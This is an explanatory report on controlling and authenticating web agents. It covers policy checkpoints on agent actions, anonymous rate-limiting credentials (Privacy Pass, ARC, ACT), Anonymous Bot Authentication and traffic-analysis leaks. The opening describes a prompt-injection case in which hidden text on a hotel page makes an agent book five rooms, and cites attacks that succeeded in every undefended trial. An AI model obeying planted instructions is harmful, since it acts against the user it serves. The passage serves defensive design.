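Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to reserve five rooms, and Inês's agent obeys. Its program, tools and permissions are unchanged, so its certificate and attestation remain valid. It still has its keys and can prove that it may make reservations. Otsuka and colleagues point out that protected hardware will still run a hijacked agent, and that nothing in the credential system detects the change of control or revokes the credential.

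Zhou examined records of attacks on an NVIDIA research assistant. Hostile instructions succeeded in every undefended trial. Zhou's signed message log made it possible to trace where the hostile text had entered, but only after the attack.

Stopping the five-room order requires a check on the action itself. Otsuka and colleagues describe checkpoints between an agent and its tools, where ordinary software checks each action against a written policy before the action takes effect. The policy can specify which tools the agent may use, in what order and under what conditions. Tern could allow one room per night, only for dates Inês has given, and require her approval for anything non-refundable. The hotel could also ask the guest to confirm any order for more than two rooms. These checks should not depend on the model's judgement, since the hostile text may already have influenced it.

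Someone has to write these limits for each task. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for supercomputers that derives the limits from the job a user has authorised, then checks whether the agent's actions fit that job. The system also compares agents across the whole computer, which could reveal agents that each stay within their limits but together cause harm.

Limits work best on narrow tools. A reservation form has a few fields that software can check, but a tool that runs code can do almost anything. As Zhou notes, knowing that an agent has such a tool isn't enough to predict what code it will run. Inês's travel agent has little need for a tool that runs code.

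Hostile text can also lead the agent to make a bad choice within the limits, such as booking the worst hotel on Inês's list. Neither a payment mandate nor these checks can prevent that. Inês could avoid the loss only by reviewing the choice before paying, or by cancelling while the hotel still allows it.

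## Anonymous tokens that limit an agent's requests

Checking each action does not stop an agent from sending too many requests that are each harmless. Suppose one of Tern's customers has his agent copy the hotel search API's entire catalogue. His searches come from the same servers and software as Inês's, so the API can't tell the two apart by IP address or browser details. As with Web Bot Auth, the API has to either block all of Tern's customers or ask for a code that makes each of them recognisable.

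In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed that agents attach an anonymous token to each request. Each customer would get a limited number of tokens, and the API would count them without learning whose they were. The proposal builds on an existing IETF standard, Privacy Pass, and adds two newer designs, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT).

### Privacy Pass

With Privacy Pass, Tern confirms that a customer is within her quota, say 100 tokens an hour. An issuer then signs the tokens, and the search API accepts each one once. If Tern let its customers have too many tokens, the issuer could stop trusting Tern.

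The issuer signs each token without seeing what it signs, so that it can't recognise the token later. The most widely used version of this method relies on RSA signatures. In a small example, each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33, and the issuer's public number is 3 and its secret number is 7.

1. The agent picks a random number, 5, as the token's nullifier, and a blinding factor, 2.
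2. It computes 2³ × 5 = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
4. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14, the issuer's signature on 5.
5. With its next search, the agent sends the API the 5 and the 14. The API checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5 and that 5 is not on its list of used nullifiers. It adds 5 to the list and runs the search.

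The issuer can't connect the token to the 7 it signed, because a nullifier of 13 with a blinding factor of 4 would also have given 7. Even with unlimited computing power, the issuer couldn't work out which pair the agent used. Real nullifiers are 32 bytes long, so two agents practically never pick the same one.

A thief who copies a used token can't spend it, because its nullifier is already on the list. Unused tokens are bearer tokens, however, so anyone who copied Tern's store of them could spend them all. The tokens also don't hide Inês from Tern, which could match every token to a customer because its servers pick the nullifiers.

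Cloudflare found three limits in these tokens:

- Every request needs its own signature. With RSA, issuing one token takes 256 bytes in each direction, or about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests.
- The agent can't safely use one token at two services, because both would see the same nullifier and could match their records. It needs a separate supply for each.
- A token stays valid until the issuer changes its key. If the API catches an attacker, it can refuse that request, but it can't recognise his other 99 tokens.

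### ARC: one credential for many requests

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) remove the first two limits. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that contains a secret number known only to the agent. For each request, the agent computes a tag that serves as a nullifier. It hashes a context, such as the service's address and the date, to a point, then divides the point by the sum of its secret number and a counter.

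Suppose the secret is 3 and each service allows three requests a day:

```
                context      counter 0     counter 1     counter 2
search API      60           60/3 = 20     60/4 = 15     60/5 = 12
hotel           120          120/3 = 40    120/4 = 30    120/5 = 24
```

If the agent uses counter 1 twice at the search API, the API receives the tag 15 twice and rejects the second request. The agent also proves in zero knowledge that the tag comes from the secret in a valid credential and that the counter is below three, so it can't make a fourth tag. On a real curve, the services can't feasibly work out the divisor, so they can't tell that 15 and 40 came from the same agent.

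The agent can send all three requests at once, since none depends on the answer to another. It also gets a new limit at each service without contacting the issuer again.

Earlier versions of ARC showed the counter to the service. A counter of 900 would reveal that the request came from a heavy user, and the service could look for 899 and 901 to find that user's other requests. The current version, by Yun and colleagues, hides the counter and uses a range proof to show that it is below the limit.

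This protection fails if an agent repeats a counter by accident. If Tern starts two processes from one saved copy of a machine, both may send the tag for counter 1. The API will refuse one of the requests, and the matching tags will show that both came from the same credential.

### ACT: a balance that the service can't see

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), which give the agent a balance that the service updates after each request without seeing it. If the service could see the balance, it could use it to recognise the agent. For example, an API that had left one agent with 867 credits could look for a later request with that balance.

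Suppose the search API gives each customer 1,000 credits a day and charges 50 for a search of all Lisbon's hotels.

1. The agent picks a nullifier and sends the API a commitment to it. The API adds 1,000 credits to the commitment and signs the total with a variant of BBS.
2. To search, the agent reveals the nullifier and the price, 50. It proves that it has a signature on this nullifier and that at least 0 credits will remain. It also sends a commitment to the new balance, 950, and a new nullifier.
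3. The API checks the proof and looks up the nullifier. If the nullifier is new, the API records it and runs the search.
4. The API signs the new commitment, and the agent has a token worth 950 credits.

The range proof works as it does with BBS credentials. The API can also return some of the credits it collects. For example, it might require 50 credits before a search and return 30 if the search takes little work.

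A copied request fails because its nullifier has already been used. However, the proof doesn't cover the search terms, so someone who intercepts the request and delivers it first could attach the proof to their own search. They couldn't spend the remaining 950 credits, because they don't know the new nullifier. Schlesinger and colleagues require an encrypted connection to prevent such interception.

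If the connection drops after the API has recorded the nullifier but before its answer arrives, an honest agent is left with a useless old token and no new one. The API therefore has to keep the answer for a while so that the agent can request it again.

Each request reveals the amount spent, the time and the IP address to the API. If only Inês's agent makes 50-credit searches, the amount alone could link them. The agent must also wait for each new token before it sends the next request, so searches in quick succession may appear to come from one agent.

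| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | one | up to a limit at each service | until the credits run out |
| Requests at the same time | yes, one per token | yes | no |
| What exposes a second use | nullifier | tag | nullifier |
| What the service learns about use | one request | the count is below the limit | the amount spent |
| Service can cut off one user | no | no | yes, by withholding the new token |

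Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, describes the limit of one request at a time as an advantage because it keeps one user from flooding a service. The same limit would slow down an agent trying to query thirty hotels at once.

A service can also give some customers more credits than others without making those customers recognisable later. In *ACT Update*, Schlesinger (2026) proposes adding a hidden access tier to the token. For example, a service might allow an agent 10 credits per request plus 20 for each tier. An agent in tier 2 could then prove that it may spend 50 credits on a search without showing its tier or balance.

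### Three credits for a pizza menu

Cloudflare built a small demonstration of ACT on the Model Context Protocol, in which a pizzeria's server offers two tools: `act-issue` creates a credential worth three requests, and `act-redeem` uses one of those requests to fetch the menu. Cloudflare called the tools by hand from a testing program, so no language model had to decide when to use them.

Three calls to `act-redeem` use up the credential. The nullifiers here are invented:

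```
call           nullifier the server sees    credits left (hidden)
act-issue      none                         3
act-redeem     4be1...                      2
act-redeem     c07a...                      1
act-redeem     93d5...                      0
```

The agent can't make a fourth call, because it would have to prove that −1 is at least 0. The server's three numbers are unrelated, so they don't show whether one customer read the menu three times or three customers read it once each.

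The demonstration doesn't check who should get credits, so an agent could call `act-issue` again and receive three more. Cloudflare suggests that the server could require an OAuth login before issuing credits, or make the agent complete a computation that takes a lot of processing power.

### What 1,000 requests cost

Cloudflare implemented the schemes in Go, using its own cryptographic library, CIRCL, and measured each step. It used 2,048-bit keys for RSA and the elliptic curve group ristretto255 for the others. Each ARC or ACT credential allowed 1,000 uses.

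The comparison included VOPRF tokens, a kind of Privacy Pass token that takes less computation. Suppose the nullifier hashes to 5 and the issuer's secret is 3. The agent multiplies 5 by a blinding factor of 4 and sends the issuer 20. The issuer returns 3 × 20 = 60, and the agent divides by 4 to get 15. To check the token later, a service multiplies 5 by 3 itself and compares the result with 15.

Adding up Cloudflare's figures gives these totals for 1,000 requests:

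| | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Total | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms | 812 KB |
| VOPRF tokens | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms | 160 KB |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms | 289 KB |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 KB |

Issuing one ARC credential is about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 VOPRF tokens, but this saves the server less than a tenth of a second. Checking the 1,000 ARC presentations then takes 683 milliseconds longer than checking the tokens. Cloudflare concludes that a server needs less computing time to issue and check single-use tokens than to check anonymous credentials. By its figures, that is true of VOPRF tokens but not of RSA tokens, which take longer in total than either type of anonymous credential.

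With RSA, however, the issuer does nearly all of the work, and a service that only checks tokens spends 37 microseconds on each.

All of these times are small for the search API. At 10 million searches a day, checking ARC presentations would take one processor core about two hours, compared with about five for ACT and 38 for Zhou's BBS+ certificates. With ACT, the API would also have to store 320 megabytes of nullifiers a day, which it could delete once that day's tokens had expired.

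An ARC presentation took 288 bytes and an ACT presentation took 1,867, mostly because ACT has a range proof and the version of ARC that Cloudflare measured did not. The February 2026 text of ARC hides the counter, and its size formula gives 1,647 bytes for a presentation with a limit of 1,000. Schlesinger and colleagues' formula gives 1,698 bytes for an ACT presentation with balances up to 1,023. Hiding the counter therefore removes almost all of ARC's size advantage, and probably some of its speed advantage.

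### Why the issuer and the service share a key

A service needs the issuer's private key to check VOPRF tokens, ARC credentials or ACT tokens. Checking an ordinary BBS credential requires a pairing because the hotel doesn't know the issuer's secret *x*. With ACT, the service knows *x* and can multiply by it directly, which avoids pairings. Yun and colleagues say much software and hardware doesn't support pairings.

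But any service that has the key can also issue credentials. If the hotel and the search API shared one, either could create unlimited credits for use at the other, and so could a thief who broke into one of them. This makes the arrangement unsuitable for a group of independent hotels, but it works for an API that issues its own credits and for Cloudflare, which can issue and check credentials for the many websites behind its network.

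BBS proofs that anyone can check would remove this restriction. A February version of *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) included such a variant of ACT. Other services could check a spend proof but would still need the issuer to sign the new balance.

### Blocking one user without a name

An attacker with an ARC credential can use his full limit at every service, even after one of them has caught him. Cloudflare first considers pairing each ARC presentation with a single-use token, which the service replaces after an acceptable request but not after an attack.

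This would stop the attacker at every service, even those that had no objection to him. If Inês's agent broke the timetable site's rules on automated visits, it would also lose access to the hotel. The agent would have to wait for one service to return a token before it could contact the next, and each service would have to judge it on a single request.

Cloudflare's second design uses ARC to enter a service and ACT after that:

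1. The issuer gives the agent an ARC credential that allows one presentation at each service.
2. On its first visit to the search API, the agent makes that presentation and receives an ACT token, say with 1,000 credits.
3. For each search, the API takes credits and returns a new token. It might charge 1 credit for an ordinary search and 200 for one that looks like part of an attack.
4. If the API is confident that a search is an attack, it returns no token.

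The blocked agent can't start again, because a second ARC presentation at the API would have the same tag. Its tokens at the hotel still work. The API also doesn't have to decide after one request whether to block an agent, since five suspicious searches at 200 credits each would use up the agent's balance.

The API still has to detect the problem while it holds the agent's request. If an agent books fifty rooms and cancels them a week later, the hotel has already returned the tokens and can't tell which token the agent has now, so a pseudonym is more useful. As with pseudonyms, the limit also depends on how many credentials the issuer gives each customer.

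### The end of ARC at the IETF

On 22 July 2026, the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC. The group had found no attractive version whose presentations would stay unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer, according to the status record for Faz-Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). Both ARC drafts expired on 3 September.

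Patton (2026) had explained the weakness to the group in May, in *Late binding with PQ privacy*. A quantum computer could work out the divisor used to make each tag. In the small example, it would recover 4 from the search API's tag of 15 and 3 from the hotel's tag of 40. Real secrets are enormous random numbers, so two divisors that close together almost certainly belong to one agent. As with BBS pseudonyms, anyone who kept the tags could match them years later.

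Privacy Pass tokens and ACT don't have this weakness, because what the issuer sees is consistent with any nullifier. A quantum computer could forge all of these tokens, but Patton expects the first attackers who have one to use it for something more valuable, such as impersonating google.com.

Patton also presented a possible replacement by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. The agent commits to a random curve, and each tag is the curve's height at a position set by the context and the counter. As with the pseudonyms that use several secrets, the tags reveal nothing as long as there are few enough of them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of tags, so the method is impractical for high limits. Patton suggests using it only for an agent's first ACT token at each service, where Cloudflare's combined design used ARC. The method still lacks a full security analysis.

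ACT has not been dropped, but the group does not appear to have adopted it as of December 2026. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes how ACT would fit into Privacy Pass. Its latest known version is dated 13 February and was due to expire on 17 August.

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Shopify and the browser makers Google, Mozilla and Microsoft. A forum post titled *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* quotes the proposal, which would let people use a valid account to get tokens they can use privately elsewhere, with rate limits and possibly private quotas.

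The blog post *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that legitimate visitors such as archive crawlers, security researchers and Tor users would be shut out because they have no issuer to vouch for them. It also predicts that people will collect tokens in bulk for abusers, and that companies will respond by demanding proof of approved hardware. Rate limits can't resolve either objection, because both concern who receives tokens, not how many requests each token allows.

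## Anonymous Bot Authentication: proving membership of a vetted group

Anonymous credit tokens let a service limit each agent without recognising it, but someone still has to decide which agents get credits. A site that has never dealt with Tern has no basis for that decision. Web Bot Auth would give the site Tern's name, but the site could use the name to block bots it finds inconvenient. In Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA), Rescorla and Barnes propose that a third party vet the operator. The site learns that the third party approved the operator, but not who the operator is.

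ABA uses the protocols from Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), a set of drafts by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. MoLE grew out of PACT, the plan by Cloudflare and several browser makers for tokens that people could carry between websites.

### From endorsement to credential

An anchor is an organisation that vets agents. The moderator checks agents and limits their requests, and can be the site itself or a separate company. Suppose the timetable site now restricts bots, acts as its own moderator and trusts an invented anchor called Heron.

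1. Tern registers with Heron, which might check that Tern is a registered company or controls a domain name. Heron then signs an endorsement, a short list of fields in a standard format.
2. Tern's agent visits the timetable site for the first time, and the site sends a challenge. The agent answers with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds an endorsement from Heron, and asks for a credential.
3. The site checks the proof, and checks that nobody has already used this endorsement there in the current time window. It then issues an ACT credential worth, say, 1,000 pages.
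4. The agent spends one credit on each page and receives an updated credential each time.

The site's records might look like this:

```
first visit:  anchor = Heron    endorsement nullifier = 3ab1...
page:         charge = 1        ACT nullifier = 90c4...
page:         charge = 1        ACT nullifier = 1f7e...
```

The site can't tell from the credentials whether the same agent read both pages, or whether it was the agent in the first line. Asking Heron wouldn't help, because the proof reveals neither the endorsement nor Heron's signature on it.

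The site can give Heron's members a higher limit than another anchor's members, but it has to treat all of Heron's members alike. If only Tern had a limit of 1,234 pages, that limit would identify Tern.

If Heron vets companies and gives each of them one endorsement, Tern's customers share the 1,000 pages. A customer who copies the whole timetable would leave none for Inês.

### Why the agent makes the general proof only once

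Heron signs the endorsement with an ordinary digital signature, not one designed for zero-knowledge proofs, so the agent needs a general-purpose proof system. Rescorla and Barnes chose Google's Longfellow.

The agent and the site first agree on the circuit of equations that the proof must satisfy. The agent hides two inputs, the endorsement and a secret tied to it. The site can see the other inputs, which include Heron's public key, the time window and the nullifier. The equations have a solution only if Heron's signature is valid and the nullifier comes from that secret.

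Longfellow's advantage is that anchors need no new cryptography. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *MoLE Protocols*, want it to work even with credentials people already hold, such as digital driving licences. But its proofs take more computation than ACT proofs, because the circuit has to reproduce every step of an ordinary signature check, including the hash function, whereas an ACT proof needs only a few equations and a range proof.

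By Cloudflare's measurements, a server can check 1,000 ACT requests in about 1.8 seconds. Assuming a general proof takes 100 milliseconds to check, checking 1,000 of them would take 100 seconds, while checking one general proof followed by 1,000 ACT requests would take about 1.9 seconds.

The division also fits the keys each check requires. Checking an ACT credential takes the issuer's private key, but a site checks only the credentials it issued, so it never has to share that key. Many unrelated sites have to check Heron's endorsements, which they can do with only Heron's public key.

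MoLE also offers a more efficient kind of endorsement, the Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Token (IHAT). An agent can use each token only once, so the anchor can control how fast the agent gains access to new sites. But a crawler that visits 10,000 sites, each with its own moderator, would need 10,000 endorsements.

### How the nullifier stops a second use

In ABA, the nullifier depends on the moderator's domain name and the time window. The agent could compute it by hashing both with its secret. Each proof contains new random numbers, but the nullifier stays the same for a given endorsement, moderator and window. If Tern's agent comes back on the same day for another 1,000 pages, the site finds `3ab1...` on its list and refuses the request.

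A thief who copies the agent's first message and resends it to the timetable site fails for the same reason. If he sends it to another site, it fails because MoLE's proof includes a hash of the challenge the agent was answering, and the other site's challenge is different.

However, the proof doesn't cover the credential request sent with it. As with ACT payments, only the encrypted connection stops someone from intercepting the message and substituting their own request.

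Heron must not know the agent's secret. If it did, Heron could compute Tern's nullifier for any site and search that site's records for it. Tern could choose the secret itself and give Heron only a hash of it to sign, but Rescorla and Barnes do not specify where the secret comes from.

The length of the window also limits how long a site can keep an agent out. Suppose the timetable site catches an agent attacking it and withholds the next credential. With a window of one day, the agent can redeem its endorsement again tomorrow under a new nullifier, and the site won't recognise it. A window of a month would lengthen the ban, but an honest agent that lost its credential through a software fault would also have to wait for the next window.

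### A mismatch with MoLE

Rescorla and Barnes want one endorsement to work at any number of moderators. They note that MoLE's nullifier does not appear to include the moderator's identity, which could prevent this. The text of *MoLE Protocols* bears them out, since it derives the nullifier only from a secret and the time window, which it calls an epoch:

```
                  ABA                                MoLE
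timetable site    hash(secret, site, day) = 3ab1...  hash(secret, day) = 77d2...
search API        hash(secret, site, day) = e05c...  hash(secret, day) = 77d2...
```

With MoLE's nullifier, the two services would both receive `77d2...` and could tell that the same endorsement had been used at each. To avoid this, an agent could visit only one of them a day. It could also collect several endorsements, but limits work only if endorsements are scarce.

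The fix looks simple. The circuit would include the moderator's domain name in the calculation, and each moderator would check that the name was its own. Rescorla and Barnes link to an entry about the problem in MoLE's public issue list. The latest known version of *MoLE Protocols* is dated 6 July 2026, thirteen days before their draft, so the mismatch appears to remain in the published text as of December.

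### What a site can still control

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), written for the Web Bot Auth group, lists reasons for authenticating bots. Rescorla and Barnes compare ABA with this list and intend to leave some of the use cases unmet.

| What the site wants to do | Possible with ABA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | yes | the credential keeps count |
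| Admit only non-profit, certified or paying bots | yes | an anchor can check this before endorsing |
| Send bots different content from people | sometimes | the site must be able to tell that an anchor endorses only bots |
| Allow or block one particular bot | no | the site can't tell an anchor's members apart |
| Audit what one bot did | no | the site can't link its visits |
| Build up a reputation for one bot | no | the anchor has to assess its members |

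A site can reward good behaviour by adding credits to an agent's credential. The credits work a little like a reputation, but the site can't look them up.

Operators also benefit because a site can accept an endorsed agent from any IP address. Tern can therefore change cloud providers, or share an address with a badly behaved bot, without losing access.

Anonymity makes some abuse harder to stop. Rescorla and Barnes point out that two operators can pool their limits if they use different sites. If Tern never visits a certain bookshop, and a book-price bot never visits the timetable site, they can swap credentials and each read 2,000 pages instead of the 1,000 it was allowed. Sites will also find it harder to spot patterns such as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts.

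If endorsements were cheap, an attacker could get around the limits by buying many of them. According to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an attacker's total access is the number of requests he can make before a site cuts off a credential, multiplied by the number of endorsements he holds. Rescorla and Barnes mention a $100 fee as one possible condition for an endorsement. At that price, a company building a training dataset might well pay $10,000 for 100 endorsements, which would let it fetch 100,000 pages per window from a site that allows 1,000 per endorsement.

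### Who could vouch for an agent

Rescorla and Barnes compare independent anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' encryption keys. Each anchor would publish its conditions, and each site would choose the anchors it trusts.

A site could also be its own anchor, but few operators would register with a small hotel's website. Operators might instead register with a content delivery network, a company that carries traffic for many sites. The network could refuse to endorse Tern at all, but it could not exclude Tern from a single customer's site at that customer's request unless the site had its own moderator.

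Mozilla's technical account of PACT, published in June 2026, allows a much wider range of anchors. An anchor can be any site that can confirm a visitor has something an attacker can't easily obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. A VPN company, for example, could vouch for its subscribers, whom many sites now block because they share IP addresses with abusers.

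Mozilla describes two ways for an agent to use the system. Inês's agent could use her credentials, so the timetable site couldn't tell from the credential whether she or the agent was visiting. If the agent misbehaved, she would lose access herself. Alternatively, Tern could act as an anchor for its customers' agents. Each customer would then have a separate limit, and someone who copied the timetable would use up only his own. But sites would have to trust Tern not to hand out endorsements too freely, and a site that could see the anchor would again know which operator was calling.

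### Narrow anchors and small groups

An agent is hidden only among the members of its anchor. If Heron endorses 400 operators under one anchor, a site can tell only that Tern is one of them. But if Heron divides them into separate anchors by purpose and country, and only three are Portuguese travel agents, the site can narrow Tern down to those three. An anchor with a single member identifies that member as surely as a signed name would. Rescorla and Barnes concede that sites could recreate some allow lists and deny lists by using many anchors with different conditions, but that this would reduce privacy.

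Narrow anchors would also weaken the protection for bots that investigate the sites they visit. A housing site can't single out a discrimination monitor among Heron's members, but it can reject every anchor that endorses monitors. The monitor is safe only if its anchor also endorses bots the site wants, such as search engines.

One remedy is for the agent to hide the anchor too, by proving that its endorsement comes from one of the anchors on the site's list without showing which. Suppose the list contains Heron and another anchor, Stork. In a common method, the agent makes a genuine proof for Heron and an invented one for Stork. Anyone can invent a Schnorr-type proof by choosing the challenge first, so the agent picks 4 as Stork's challenge. The two challenges must add up to a number the agent can't control, say 9. Heron's challenge must therefore be 5, and the agent can answer it only because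 it holds Heron's endorsement. The site sees a 4 and a 5 and can't tell which one the agent chose. IHAT uses this kind of proof, while Longfellow puts the choice of anchor inside the circuit.

A dishonest site can still narrow down which anchor endorsed an agent. It could show the agent a list of sixteen anchors, fifteen of them fake, so only the real one could have endorsed it. It could also show different lists on different visits and observe which ones the agent can satisfy. If the site can recognise the agent between visits by other means, such as its IP address, four lists of eight are enough to identify one anchor among sixteen.

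MoLE's defence is to make each site publish its list and show everyone the same one. Schlesinger and colleagues expect browser makers and other suppliers of client software to check this, and to hold back endorsements until enough people have them. Tern's agent runs on Tern's servers, so Tern would have to make these checks itself, but it can't easily know how many other operators hold Heron's endorsement.

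### Device makers and other gatekeepers

Mozilla presents PACT as an alternative to schemes in which a device maker vouches for the visitor. It criticises two of them:

- Google's Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have told a site which browser, operating system and device the visitor was using. Mozilla objects that device makers would have decided which systems were acceptable and sites would have decided which browsers were. If sites had adopted lists of approved browsers, a new one could hardly have entered the market.
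- Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, do not link a person's visits together. Mozilla credits them with showing that private rate limits work. But only someone with an approved device, running software that Apple's rules allow, can get a token. Apple also can't simply admit other anchors, because the tokens stay private only if the party that vets the user and the party that issues the token do not collude.

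Mozilla makes a browser that would have needed other companies' approval, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The objection is still sound for agents. Tern's agent runs on rented servers, so no phone or laptop maker can vouch for it, even if it behaves well. A site that wants to prevent excessive traffic needs a limit on each visitor, not proof of approved hardware.

Even if anyone can become an anchor, sites may accept only a few. Suppose a site trusts twenty hidden anchors and one starts selling endorsements to spammers. The site gets more spam but can't tell which anchor is responsible. Its safest response is to keep only the few largest, and it would probably drop a small anchor for archive crawlers. Mozilla acknowledges that this could create a new kind of gatekeeper.

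Its proposed remedy is to count abuse for each anchor without revealing any one visitor's anchor. An agent endorsed by Heron could split the number 1 into 58 and −57 and send each part to a different server. Neither part reveals the 1 on its own. Each server adds up the numbers it receives for Heron, and the sum of the two totals is the number of Heron's agents in the group being measured. The site could use these counts to compare abusive traffic with the rest. The method would need some protection against agents that lie about their anchor, and MoLE's section on this feedback is still only a note to discuss it.

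Hiding the anchor also forces a site to give every newcomer the same starting limit. If the site would allow 1,000 pages for a paid subscription but only 50 for a solved CAPTCHA, everyone has to start with 50. The site can raise an agent's limit later, but an agent that needs 300 pages on its first visit can't get them.

ABA can avoid both problems because it lets the site see the anchor by default and makes hiding it optional. This default seems reasonable for companies, since a site learns little from knowing that a business association vetted the operator. It would be a worse default if operators like Tern became anchors for individual customers, because knowing which websites a person has accounts with could reveal their health or politics.

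Moderators may become gatekeepers too. If one company moderates thousands of sites, it sees more abuse and can respond to it better, which gives more sites a reason to use it. If it penalises an agent for behaviour on one site, the agent could lose access to every site the company moderates. Mozilla replies that each site can still choose its moderator, but admits that this can't reverse the existing concentration among companies that sell bot protection.

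### Where the drafts stand after IETF 127

MoLE took shape at a workshop that Cloudflare hosted in London in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reported to a W3C group that the participants' first priority was to spare people repeated checks as they move between sites, and that this included agents in browsers. They planned a side meeting at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. The IETF has since created a mailing list for MoLE, which is expressly not a working group list.

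Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) state in *MoLE HTTP Transport* that MoLE targets browser deployments. This matters for agents like Tern's because several of MoLE's privacy protections depend on browser makers. A program on a server could still send MoLE's messages, since they travel in ordinary web headers, and the architecture draft mentions autonomous crawlers.

| Draft | Latest known version | Stated expiry |
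|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | 19 July 2026 | 20 January 2027 |
| MoLE architecture, protocols and transport | 6 July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |

All of these are still proposals by individuals, and none seems to have been updated since the IETF's 127th meeting on 14–20 November. Flanagan, writing about agent identity at that meeting, mentions the sessions on OAuth, the identity of running software and tracing what agents do under delegation, but not MoLE, though participants may have discussed it elsewhere.

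Much of the design is also unfinished. Rescorla and Barnes warn that ABA has not yet had significant security analysis. Schlesinger and colleagues have not settled how a site tells an agent the price in ACT credits, or how anchors and moderators replace their keys, so two companies could not build compatible systems from these texts.

Work on identifying agents also continues, although Nottingham's list of use cases expired in October. In November, Rijo reported that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, was taking agent identity to the IETF. A Cloudflare engineer helped write MoLE, and the company was at the same time promoting a joint approach to identifying agents and managing their traffic.

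## What an agent's requests reveal whatever its credential hides

Suppose the cryptography works perfectly, so the hotel cannot link two of the agent's proofs and learns nothing about the attributes the agent hides. The hotel may still be able to identify the agent's principal from the few attributes the agent disclosed or from information outside the credential.

### Three agents in a million

Suppose a million agents hold the same type of credential. They come from 30 countries and 20 operators, run 10 model versions, and each have one of 50 spending limits, from €20 to €1,000 in steps of €20. That makes 30 × 20 × 10 × 50 = 300,000 possible combinations. If every value is equally common and independent of the others, only about three agents share each combination.

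| What the agent discloses | Agents that fit |
|---|---|
| Country | 33,333 |
| Country and operator | 1,667 |
| Country, operator and model version | 167 |
| The same three, and a limit of exactly €600 | 3 |
| The same three, and a limit from €520 to €600 | 17 |
| The same three, and "my limit covers €140" | 147 |
| Country, operator, and "my limit covers €140" | 1,467 |

A yes-or-no answer protects the people who give the common answer. Here a "yes" reveals little because 44 of the 50 limits cover €140. If the room cost €980, only two limits would cover it, and a "yes" would narrow the candidates to about seven agents.

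Real attributes are neither independent nor evenly spread. If all of Tern's agents run version 4.1, an agent that discloses its operator reveals nothing more by disclosing its version. But if Tern has only 40 customers in Portugal, disclosing just the country and operator narrows the possible customers to those 40, just as a small anchor narrows the possibilities in Anonymous Bot Authentication.

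### What the network sees

Encryption hides the content of a request, but an internet provider can usually still see which site the request goes to. The agent looks up the site's domain name before connecting and normally sends the name again, unencrypted, as it opens the connection.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the domain names reveal. Research agents are easy targets because they visit 70 to 140 domains to answer one question. The attacker runs a similar agent on various prompts and records the domains it visits for each. He then gives a language model five of these examples and the victim's list of domains, and asks it to guess the victim's prompt.

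A second language model rated how closely the guesses matched 20 original prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guesses scored 0.77 for having the same purpose and 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for having the same meaning. The headline claim of recovering "over 73%" refers to the first two scores, not the share of prompts guessed correctly. An observer might learn, for example, that someone is comparing medical treatments without learning which ones.

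In another test, agents browsed for a simulated week on behalf of invented people, each described by 32 traits. Seven sessions were typically enough for the attack to infer 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and the maximum was 19. The researchers had stated or implied five of each person's traits in the prompts. The attack did best on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but most Americans have health insurance and are not veterans.

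These agents ran on the user's own computer, without a VPN. Inês's agent runs on Tern's servers, so her internet provider sees only that she is connected to Tern. Tern's hosting company can see which domains the agents contact, but only for all of Tern's customers combined.

Her connection to Tern can itself reveal something about her. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), patterns in the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent can identify the agent and so hint at the user's occupation. Someone who uses an agent to diagnose diseases, for instance, may well be a doctor.

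Later work used only the size, timing and direction of packets, the small pieces in which data travels. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of prompt was used with 76.7% accuracy. In 2,838 runs by teams of agents, it identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. An observer between Tern and its model supplier might therefore learn the model version that the credential hides. But the classifier had trained on traffic from the same fairly small models and only had to choose from a known list.

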